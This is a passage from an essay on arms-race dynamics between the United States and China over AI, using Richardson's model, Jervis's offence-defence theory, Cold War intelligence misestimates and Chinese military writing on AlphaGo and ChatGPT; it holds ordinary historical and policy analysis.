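| Each overestimates by 1, k = 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Accurate estimates, k = 0.6 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 | None |

After two years, the mild misreading and the runaway race look almost the same, so an observer early in a rivalry could easily mistake one for the other.

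Misreading can also cause a runaway race by itself, if the error grows with the rival's arms. If each side overestimates the other by half, the effect is the same as raising k from 0.3 to 0.45, which raises the resting level from 5 to 20. If each overestimates the other by two thirds, the effective k reaches 0.5, equal to a, and there is no resting level. An agency that adds a fixed safety margin to its estimate of a rival does limited damage, while one that always inflates its estimate by a large percentage could turn a stable rivalry into an unstable one.

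If the states differ, with k and a for one and l and b for the other, the condition becomes ab > kl. A nervous state with k = 0.6 can still reach a resting point with a calm one whose l is 0.3 if a and b are both 0.5, because ab is then 0.25 and kl is 0.18. The two settle at about 15.7 and 11.4, well above the 5 that two calm states would reach, but the calm state's weaker reaction prevents a runaway race without any agreement.

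The model leaves out most of what officials argue about. Its states react mechanically, without considering what the rival wants, bargaining, or learning from experience. The value of g stays the same even if a new government comes to power or the two sides sign a treaty. The equations do not predict when an arms race leads to war. They also treat all arms as alike, so a fort provokes a rival as much as a bomber does.

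### Attack and defence in general-purpose AI

Jervis addressed that last omission by asking whether it is easier to attack or to defend, and whether outsiders can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. The answer to the first question helps explain why k is high or low. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than its rival added. The rival's next response is smaller again, and the race settles down. When attack has the advantage, each side has to match or exceed the other's increases, and also has a reason to strike first. Combining the answers to both questions gives four situations.

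| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell attack from defence | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Outsiders can tell attack from defence | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and others get some warning | Doubly stable |

A general-purpose AI model belongs in the top row, because it can help a bank's engineer find and repair software flaws or help an intruder find and exploit them. Unlike planes or missiles, AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

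Jervis didn't think the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons had to be perfect. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, some diplomats argued that any weapon could serve either purpose. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still recognize clear cases on either side, even without an exact dividing line. Jervis added that weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive. By that test, a government that collects software flaws and keeps them secret is preparing to attack, while one that reports them so that companies can fix them is defending. Officials may therefore be able to tell whether a rival is using a model for attack or defense, even if the model itself doesn't show it. But secret collections are hard to see, so reassuring conduct is much more visible than threatening conduct.

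It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. Jervis measures the balance by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. A defender who repairs a software flaw denies it to every attacker, but an attacker needs only one flaw that remains. The balance may well shift after a model's release. At first, attackers can use the flaws the model finds before anyone repairs them, but a year later the model may have made software safer than before. If so, rivals have most reason to be nervous in the weeks after a release. Officials' beliefs about the balance also matter. According to Jervis, European leaders before 1914 wrongly thought that attack had the advantage, and armed and planned accordingly.

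Some scholars doubt that these conditions help as much as Jervis thought. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, reassurance is harder because every state buys defensive weapons, so buying them proves little about a state's motives. General-purpose AI fails at least the first of Montgomery's conditions. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further and argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost invariably leads them to compete. He may be right that competition is almost inevitable, but its intensity still matters, since states in Richardson's model are competing whether they settle at 5 or at 20.

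### Why the same technology alarms a rival more in some countries

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, yet this has never alarmed Washington as much as China's technological rise. That would be strange if the technology alone determined how threatening it looked. Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), offers an explanation based on dual-use distinguishability, which is how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. Earlier writers had looked mainly at the technology, such as how easily a model moves from one task to another. Kot argues that distinguishability also depends on the country that has the technology.

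A foreign official may treat a country's civilian technology as military by default when its private companies are subordinate to the state and its civilian and military industries are closely connected. A government that owns a company, controls its loans or has a say in choosing its board can more easily make it hand over technology. If the army regularly buys from commercial firms, or if those firms grew out of the arms industry, the official has more reason to expect that civilian technology will reach the army.

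Kot supports this with a single case study, American export controls on China, using process tracing, which follows the steps by which a cause is supposed to have produced its effect. Since the 1990s, Washington had approved exports of dual-use goods to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This required officials to tell the two kinds of user apart, which, according to Kot, became harder as China's companies, state and army became more intertwined, especially under Xi Jinping. Washington added more Chinese firms to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that American companies need special permission to supply. Then, on October 7, 2022, it largely stopped trying to sort users and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

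Reactions to those rules show that a response can be as ambiguous as what prompted it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rules aimed to limit China's military capacity, not to decouple the two economies. A chip industry expert told the *New York Times* that the rules would have seemed like an act of war five years earlier. Kot notes that scholars disagree on whether such controls are defensive, because they protect a country's technology, or offensive, because they hold back another country's industry.

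Kot acknowledges that one case can't show whether the theory holds elsewhere. The thesis also risks exaggerating the contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China, and the ties between civilian and military industry are too complex to measure on a simple scale. China's economy and armed forces also grew stronger during the same decades that the boundaries within them blurred, so Washington might have tightened its controls because of that strength alone. Kot suggests that further research could control for how threatening China seemed, to help separate the two explanations.

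The thesis also examines only how Americans see China, although its argument should apply in both directions. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are even more closely combined in American defence innovation than in China's, and notes that American AI companies which once refused military work increasingly accept it. If the theory is right, Chinese officials should find it harder and harder to tell American AI companies from the American state.

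### Is it an arms race?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Many accept, however, that countries could have an arms race in military AI. The defence analyst Paul Scharre says that an arms race requires abnormal growth in two or more countries' military spending, and that spending on military AI is far below that level. Justin Sherman also objects to the term, because researchers in many countries develop AI together and because "AI" covers many different technologies.

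Kot accepts that neither country is spending abnormal amounts on AI weapons, but defends "arms race" as an imperfect metaphor for competition driven by fear of falling behind. In reply to Sherman, Kot argues that governments decide how freely people and technology cross borders, as the chip controls showed. The objection that AI is many technologies is weaker now that a single model can do many kinds of work.

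Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. In Richardson's terms, Scharre's x is spending on AI weapons, while Kot's is closer to the whole national effort in AI. Neither a high level nor fast growth in the national effort would prove that there is a race, because in a race each side does more in response to the other. Suppose two countries ignore each other, so that k = 0, but their companies have many customers, so that g = 3. With a = 0.5, each settles at 6, which is higher than the 5 reached by the two rivals who were reacting to each other. An official who sees only a rival's rapid growth, and assumes that her own country is the cause or the target, may react to a race that doesn't exist, and she will have started one if the rival's officials then react to her.

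Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid provoking a race of this kind, which they warn would risk defeat, war, and the loss of human control over AI far more capable than people. Losing control would threaten both countries whoever is ahead, but this shared danger may not lead them to hold back together. Jervis argued that when a total breakdown is the worst outcome for both sides, they may find themselves in a game of Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will not give way. Officials in both capitals could agree that an unrestrained race might end in disaster and still keep racing because each expects the other to stop first.

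## Earlier arms races in which capabilities were read as intentions

Richardson's equations show how a misreading could feed an arms race, but not how often officials have misread a rival or how much harm it did them. Historians can study this in old arms races once archives open, by comparing what one government believed with what the other was doing. Most of the open files are American, so the comparison is lopsided. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff notes that historians still know too little about how Soviet intelligence judged the West, though the available evidence suggests that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated Western belligerence. Garthoff is a harsh critic of the American alarmists of the 1970s, so his figures are more reliable than his judgments.

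### The naval scare of 1909

From 1898 Germany wrote its battleship programme into law, so Britain could look up how many ships it meant to build. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every older battleship, so the count of ships on each side restarted almost from zero. A German law of 1908 raised the building rate to four of the new ships a year. That winter the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that Germany had promised orders for two ships before the German parliament had approved the money, and that the arms maker Krupp was expanding its capacity to make heavy guns. Some of the warnings came from Herbert Mulliner, head of a British ordnance company that wanted naval contracts.

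The Admiralty concluded that Germany might be building ahead of its published timetable and could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It asked for six new ships, and cabinet members who wanted to spend less offered four. The opposition took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait," and Britain ordered eight.

Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, had promised the early orders largely to get better prices from the shipyards. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger British programme in cabinet, later wrote that there had been no secret German ships.

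The British were right about the fleet's purpose, though. In 1897 Tirpitz had named England as Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea, and he wanted a navy strong enough that Britain would rather make concessions than fight it. Britain's well-founded suspicion made a false figure easier to believe. The scare shows why claims about a rival's strength need to be checked separately from its intentions, even when the rival really is unfriendly.

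In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a way out of the naval race. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany found itself at war, and Britain wanted Germany to give up or slow a new expansion of its fleet. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and Tirpitz and the Kaiser kept most of their expansion. Each side could take the other's refusal as proof of bad faith, although each was protecting what it thought its security required. Britain then concentrated its battleships in the North Sea and relied more on the French fleet in the Mediterranean, which tied it more closely to Germany's enemy. The mission's failure suggests that talks can deepen suspicion if each government first asks for what the other is least able to give up.

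### Ten bombers over Moscow

In April 1955, American observers in Moscow saw as many as ten Type 37 bombers, which NATO called the Bison, flying together in practice for the May Day parade. A year earlier they had seen only one of the new four-engined jets. This sighting was the only observation behind the US Air Force's production estimates, recorded in *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council held by the National Security Archive. The Air Force reasoned that if ten could fly at once, at least 17 must exist, and that production must therefore have started in August 1954. From that date it calculated that there would be 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when factories would be turning out 13 a month.

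Rain cancelled the parade, but photographs of the rehearsals raised the count of Bison bombers to at least 13, according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955). At a more famous air show in July, Soviet pilots apparently flew the same ten Bisons past the stand in different formations, so that spectators thought they had seen at least 20, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. By the usual rules of thumb, 20 in the air meant up to 40 in all. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) instead describes the same ten bombers, of two types, passing six times. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* also supposes that the ten Bisons were all that existed then, which is hard to reconcile with the 13 in the spring photographs.

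Between 1955 and 1957 American agencies forecast a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

A trick at an air show can't explain an error of that size. Analysts also assumed they knew what Soviet generals wanted. In a 1956 estimate, they admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on their own view of how Soviet leaders "may assess their future requirements". They judged that Moscow would have to depend mainly on bombers for long-range attack, but it soon decided to concentrate on missiles. Garthoff describes a similar mistake about aerial tankers. American analysts expected the Soviets, who had never refuelled a plane in flight, to have as many as 850 tankers by 1959, but they acquired about 70. American planners thought tankers were essential and assumed their Soviet counterparts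 did too. In the April 1955 briefing, analysts were "at a loss to explain" why the Soviets had also built the Bear, a heavy bomber with propellers. It became the mainstay of the Soviet heavy bomber force.

The air show strengthened American demands for more bombers. In July 1956 U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. The White House could then refuse Air Force requests for extra B-52s, according to a CIA text reprinted in *Metz, France*, but it could not publish the evidence without revealing the flights, so the argument continued. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* estimated that 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears were probably in service by 1957, compared with forecasts of about 90 and 130. The next year's estimate cut the forecast for 1959 from between 250 and 450 heavy bombers to between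 100 and 150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son and aide.

The United States eventually built 744 B-52s. It would have built many of them anyway, but by exaggerating their own strength, the Soviets gave the Air Force a better argument for building them.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the same type of rocket carried Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Commentators have since called both AlphaGo's victory and DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment". Sputnik made American forecasts worse. Before 1957 analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After Sputnik they changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and sharply raised the number of missiles they expected.

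| Date of forecast | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs ready to fire in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| In the year after Sputnik | Joint estimates of the agencies | Up to 500 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | About 50 |
| September 1961 | The other agencies | 10 to 25 |
| Later count | Garthoff | 4 |

The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures come from the estimate in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Soviets had found their first ICBM too cumbersome and decided to wait for a better one.

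Soviet secrecy left U.S. analysts with little evidence, and they disagreed about what it meant when the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long time in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force took the pause as a sign that the missile worked and that Moscow was already deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the Soviets had run into problems. Meanwhile the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that senior generals thought the boasts were bluff.

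In the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Joan and John Bird point out that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Each service expected the forecasts to affect its share of the defence budget, and politicians who wanted to discredit President Eisenhower used leaked figures. But according to Garthoff, intelligence officers also sincerely thought worst-case estimates were more prudent, expecting that a guess that was too high would at worst give the country more defence than it needed. Hardly anyone considered that the American response might change what the Soviets built.

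U-2 flights could provide better evidence of Soviet missile strength, but they risked provoking Moscow. Eisenhower stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because Moscow objected to the violation of its airspace and partly because he hoped for arms control talks. American satellites began to return photographs in August 1960, and within about a year the photographs had shown that the Soviet Union was not ahead.

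By then Washington had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. From 1963 to 1967 the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers, by Garthoff's count, and in the next five years the Soviet Union added 1,050. The Soviet Union may have been responding to the American buildup, though each side had other reasons to build. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces back to the missile gap patterns that persisted throughout the nuclear arms race. Soviet secrecy meant Khrushchev's bluff could work for four years, but it also led Americans to prepare for a force he did not have.

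### Errors in the other direction

Officials would have done well to stay calm in 1909, 1955 and 1957, but not in the 1930s. In June 1935 Britain signed an agreement with Hitler's government that limited the German navy to 35% of British tonnage, the kind of restraint that Haldane had failed to get. The British had worried about German ships in the years before 1914, and many people in London took the agreement as evidence that Hitler's aims were limited. But German shipyards could not have reached the ceiling for years, so Hitler gave up very little by accepting it, and limits on ships were no evidence about his plans on land. Germany also cheated by declaring the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, when the real figure was more than 41,000. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after he had taken Austria and most of Czechoslovakia.

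American analysts made a milder version of this mistake soon after the missile gap. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 400 and 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force's dissent went no higher than 900. The analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would not try to match the United States. Garthoff finds this assumption difficult to understand, because Washington also said it mainly wanted deterrence, yet had opted for more than 1,000 ICBMs. Analysts had also underestimated the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, first expecting about 250 launchers when the number reached 709. Americans judged Soviet weapons by the danger to the United States, while Soviet generals worried about the American bombers and missiles just across their borders.

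### Team B

These low forecasts made the Soviet build-up look more alarming. In 1975 a panel of outside advisers to the president complained that the intelligence agencies were too complacent about it. The next year the CIA's director, George Bush, let three groups of outsiders review the agencies' secret evidence. The group on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, had twelve weeks for its review and became famous as Team B. Its members acknowledged in the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organisers had deliberately chosen people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

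Team B's main complaint was that the agencies practised "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to think like Americans. The mistake about the tankers partly supports this. But Team B made its own assumption, that Soviet leaders sought worldwide dominance and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and it interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. It forecast that the Soviets would have 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by 1984, but they had 235. It reported an intense military build-up just after Soviet leaders had cut back the rate of military spending, which they did not raise for the next nine years. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them. According to Garthoff, Team B regarded this lack of evidence as ominous, though by Bayes' rule it should have reassured the team slightly.

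Team B changed official estimates less than its reputation suggests. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), senators rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate "180 degrees", and Garthoff agrees that its direct effect was small. It had more influence through leaks to newspapers, which helped opponents of arms control. Pipes and two of the team's advisers, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, later served under Ronald Reagan, who expanded American nuclear forces.

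Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and other habits that continue to distort American assessments of adversaries. The Senate committee also considered outside review legitimate and praised the two groups that dealt with technical questions. But it objected that drawing a panel from one side of the debate had predetermined the outcome.

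### A renunciation that nobody could check

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The promise was sincere, and by 1973 the stocks were gone. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

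The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and many of them believed that the Americans were cheating too. American counterintelligence reportedly encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false hints through a double agent. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he believed in a hidden American programme until he toured the supposed sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. It is less clear what the top leaders believed. Some may have wanted a weapon that their rival had given up, and used the suspicion as an excuse.

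Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. American restraint was sincere but had failed to persuade Soviet leaders, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and neither government could inspect the other's laboratories.

### Agreements that worked

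During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the hotline. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier planes were flying toward the Egyptian coast to help an American ship, the *Liberty*, which Israeli forces had attacked. The message was useful even if Kosygin distrusted Johnson's wider aims, because it explained one alarming movement when Soviet commanders would see it.

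In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. From 1988 they gave at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch, including the launch area and the expected impact area. But in January 1995 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack because the notice Norway had sent Moscow weeks earlier had not reached them.

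These were modest agreements, and neither required a government to give up an advantage. In 1946 the United States had proposed the much more ambitious Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Unilateral steps have sometimes succeeded too. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and from its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. There was no treaty or inspection, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its cuts. Gorbachev already had reason to want them, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and he could lose control of warheads scattered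 across it. A rival may return a gesture quickly when it already wants to do the same thing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Besides AI's general-purpose character, Hatz lists other objections to comparing it with nuclear weapons. AI is software that is hard to detect, comes largely from private developers, and changes fast and unpredictably. She argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, since people can learn from it that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the differences affect some of these cases more than others.

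A model release is weaker evidence of a government's aims when a private company developed the model. Soviet officers staged the 1955 flypast, and the German navy ordered the ships that frightened Britain in 1909, but a company may release a model without considering foreign governments. Companies do have their own reasons to exaggerate, as do people who sell to the military. Any firm that could win contracts by describing a foreign model as a threat has the same incentive Mulliner had.

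Fears of a missile gap ended because Soviet ICBM launchers were large, fixed and few enough to find in satellite photographs. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the picture doesn't show how many copies of a model are running inside or what they are doing. An open-weights release lets a rival examine the model itself, whereas the CIA had no Soviet bomber to examine in 1955, so misreadings of capability should be smallest for open models. Analysts could still disagree about intentions, as Team B and the intelligence agencies disagreed about what the Soviets wanted despite having the same satellite data.

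The pace is different too. Analysts needed about three years to correct the bomber forecasts and four to correct the missile forecasts, but the leading AI model can change within weeks. An assessment may be out of date before anyone finds its errors, while a policy based on it, such as an export ban, stays in force. Frequent releases could also help, because an official who wrote down what she expected from the rival's next model would find out within months whether she was right, and could correct herself much sooner than the analysts of the 1950s did.

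Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons may be the closest parallel to AI. Like a biological laboratory, a computing centre can do harmless and dangerous work in the same building with the same equipment. A government that promised not to train a model for attacking power grids would be asking its rival to take its word, much as Nixon did.

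## How Chinese officials and strategists have read American AI releases

The Chinese government's files on American AI will stay closed for decades, if Beijing ever opens them. But Chinese officers and defence engineers publish a good deal about foreign technology, and ministers, state media and company researchers have commented on particular American models. These sources are better evidence of what Chinese readers say they fear than of what the leadership believes. The evidence is strongest for the earliest case, a program that played a board game.

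### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Wuzhen, in eastern China. Official media covered the Wuzhen match heavily, but censors barred websites from showing it live. Kania (2017), in *AlphaGo and Beyond*, thought the ban might reflect sensitivity about Google, which had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and hacking.

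After the match against Lee, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, held high-level seminars on AlphaGo. Kania points out that the PLA, which usually learns from other countries' wars, was this time learning from a game. Go players have to judge a complicated position and plan many moves ahead, so some officers concluded that a similar program could one day help a commander make decisions in battle. Some expected a battlefield "singularity", when machines would fight too fast for people to follow and keeping a person in control of each weapon would be a handicap.

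According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the PLA took AlphaGo's victory and AI's success at poker as proof that AI could be used in wargames. Chinese developers then built AlphaWar, a wargame inspired by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The PLA also began training officers on Mozi, a simulation of joint operations in which developers can train AI agents. Armies had run wargames on computers long before AlphaGo, so the PLA might have built such systems anyway, but later or with less money.

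### Measuring the effect

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation at Columbia University, Xiao used a dataset of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to try to measure how much of the PLA's interest in AI was due to AlphaGo. This required an estimate of how many articles the PLA would have published if AlphaGo had never played, because writing about military AI might have grown anyway and a simple count before and after the match would not account for that.

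The synthetic control method makes this estimate from subjects that the event should not have affected. The researcher takes a weighted average of several comparison series, choosing the weights so that the average follows the series of interest as closely as possible before the event. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The researcher then keeps the same weights after the event and measures the gap:

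gap = actual number of articles − (w₁ × first comparison series + w₂ × second comparison series + …)

Here is an invented example with two comparison series, in which a weight of one half on each gives a perfect fit before 2016.

| Year | Articles on military AI | Articles on logistics | Articles on satellites | Synthetic series | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2014 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
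| 2015 | 28 | 30 | 26 | 28 | 0 |
| 2016 | 48 | 30 | 34 | 32 | 16 |

The estimated effect in 2016 is 16 articles above the 32 expected, an increase of 50%. Comparing 2016 directly with 2015 would have given 20, because it would have included four articles of ordinary growth.

To check whether a gap of that size could be an accident, researchers then pretend that the event happened to each comparison series in turn and measure the gap that appears. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) used this method on an online archive of scientific papers. Authors posted 47,127 mathematics papers from January to August 2026, 11.9% more than the 42,113 in the synthetic series. In each of the four previous years, the gap had been under 2%. Among the 15 subject areas that passed a test of fit, mathematics showed the largest break relative to its earlier errors. A given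 subject would rank first by chance one time in 15 (about 0.067). That is the lowest probability the test can give with 15 subjects, so the method needs many good comparison series before anyone can be very confident in its results.

Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI, and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China. Xiao also concludes from a qualitative analysis that the Chinese military treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power in AI. AlphaGo was an index in Jervis's terms, because DeepMind wasn't trying to tell Beijing anything. The broader claim is that governments judge each other's technology by what their companies can do.

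This is a reasonable way to judge capability, but it leaves out whether the military can get a company's help. DeepMind's researchers worked in Britain for an American company, and the American military could not simply order them to build it a battle planner. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. A Chinese officer who treated Google's abilities as the Pentagon's would have overestimated American military AI at that point, though he might reasonably have expected Google or its competitors to be more willing to help in a crisis.

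The estimate of AlphaGo's effect also includes the effect of anything else that increased writing about military AI at about the same time without affecting the comparison series. One candidate is the Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve the American military's lead through new technology, which the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced in late 2014. Another is the pair of reports on AI policy that the White House published in 2016. In July 2017 the Chinese government adopted a national AI plan, which gave officers a career reason to write about the subject. The first months after the match are therefore better evidence of AlphaGo's effect than the later years.

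A count of articles also measures attention, and articles take little effort to write. An officer who wanted money for a laboratory could cite AlphaGo whether or not it had frightened him, much as the US Air Force cited the Bison flypast of 1955. The increase is not direct evidence of intentions either. The PLA could have written more about AI because it thought the United States had become more aggressive, or because it had seen that the technology worked.

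### Admiration and anxiety

Chinese strategists' own writing gives a better idea of what they thought. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng collected every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The 140 articles date from 1988 to 2022 and total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. Zeng read all the articles and used software to count words.

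The first article, from 1988, was about computer systems that help managers make decisions. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, thought American progress should give China "some sense of urgency". Few articles followed until 2015 and 2016, when the number began to rise quickly. Zeng attributes the rise to both the Third Offset and AlphaGo. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, another 2017 article, Kania also traced the PLA's early thinking about AI to its close study of the Third Offset and other American defence programmes.

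With the Third Offset, the Pentagon declared its purpose, which many Chinese strategists thought was to use AI to keep America's military advantage over China and Russia. AlphaGo showed that the technology could do remarkable things. Officials who already believed that Washington wanted AI for war had more reason to worry after AlphaGo. Without the Third Offset, AlphaGo would probably have caused more wonder than alarm.

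The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles, co-written by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, explains how AlphaGo works and what it could do for an army. In another article, Hu wrote that China had drawn inspiration from AlphaGo and "Deep Green", a Pentagon project to help commanders plan, without distinguishing a company's game-playing program from a weapons agency's research. Hu thought a country could catch up in tanks and ships by buying better equipment, and in computer networks by taking its time. With AI, Hu wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave the time. This fear did not depend on any particular belief about what Washington planned to do.

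Ninety of the 140 articles (64%) mention the United States. The writers named it more often than all other countries combined, with Russia second. They treated it both as a rival and as an example to copy. Many saw the White House reports of 2016 as a sign that Washington meant to make AI a national strategy. The Chinese government's 2017 plan has much in common with those reports, from its main goals to its detailed recommendations. Zeng argues that Chinese writers mostly wanted to narrow the gap with the United States, while Americans in the same years worried about losing their lead or said they had already lost it.

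So experts in each country rated the other country as stronger than that country's own experts did. In Richardson's model, this kind of mutual overestimate leads both sides to build up their arms. Some of the Chinese writers did not want to hurry, though. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that an army that reorganised itself around a vague idea of AI would get "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Zeng found few others so cautious.

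Zeng's sample probably overstates the enthusiasm, since people who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title usually think the combination matters. The share that mention the United States is also hard to interpret by itself. Chinese articles about submarines or logistics may well mention the American military just as often, because it is the strongest in the world. Zeng acknowledges that open publications don't represent the PLA's official position or include its secret assessments. Open publications may be more admiring or more alarmist than what officers tell their superiors.

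### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than eight weeks after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Beijing's response in 2023 focused mostly on China's own industry and public. In April the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and to guarding against its risks. That month regulators also published draft rules for chatbots and similar services. The final rules, which took effect in August, were milder. For example, the draft required model output to be true and accurate, while the final version asked companies to take steps to improve accuracy.

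Companies that want to offer such a service to the public now have to document where their training data came from and pass tests covering 31 safety risks, according to an analysis in Lawfare. They also have to file a plan for what happens when the model produces forbidden content. These rules suggest that officials first saw ChatGPT as a technology that could expose Chinese users to forbidden content, and also as a product that Chinese companies needed to match. Zeng lists ChatGPT with AlphaGo among the American advances that shocked Chinese strategists, but his articles stop in 2022, so they offer little evidence of how strategists reacted to it. ChatGPT's effect is also hard to separate from that of the chip controls, which gave Beijing a strong reason to support its AI industry even if OpenAI had released nothing.

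In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, gave a full page to an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, apparently the same Hu who had written about AlphaGo. The LessWrong post *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026) argues that foreigners make too little use of such writing when they judge China's ambitions.

### Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

On April 7, 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, as the World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* reported. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected companies access, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* lists the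 eleven launch partners, all American, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. IAPP's *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks* quotes Anthropic's reason for the project, which was "for cyber defenders to come out ahead".

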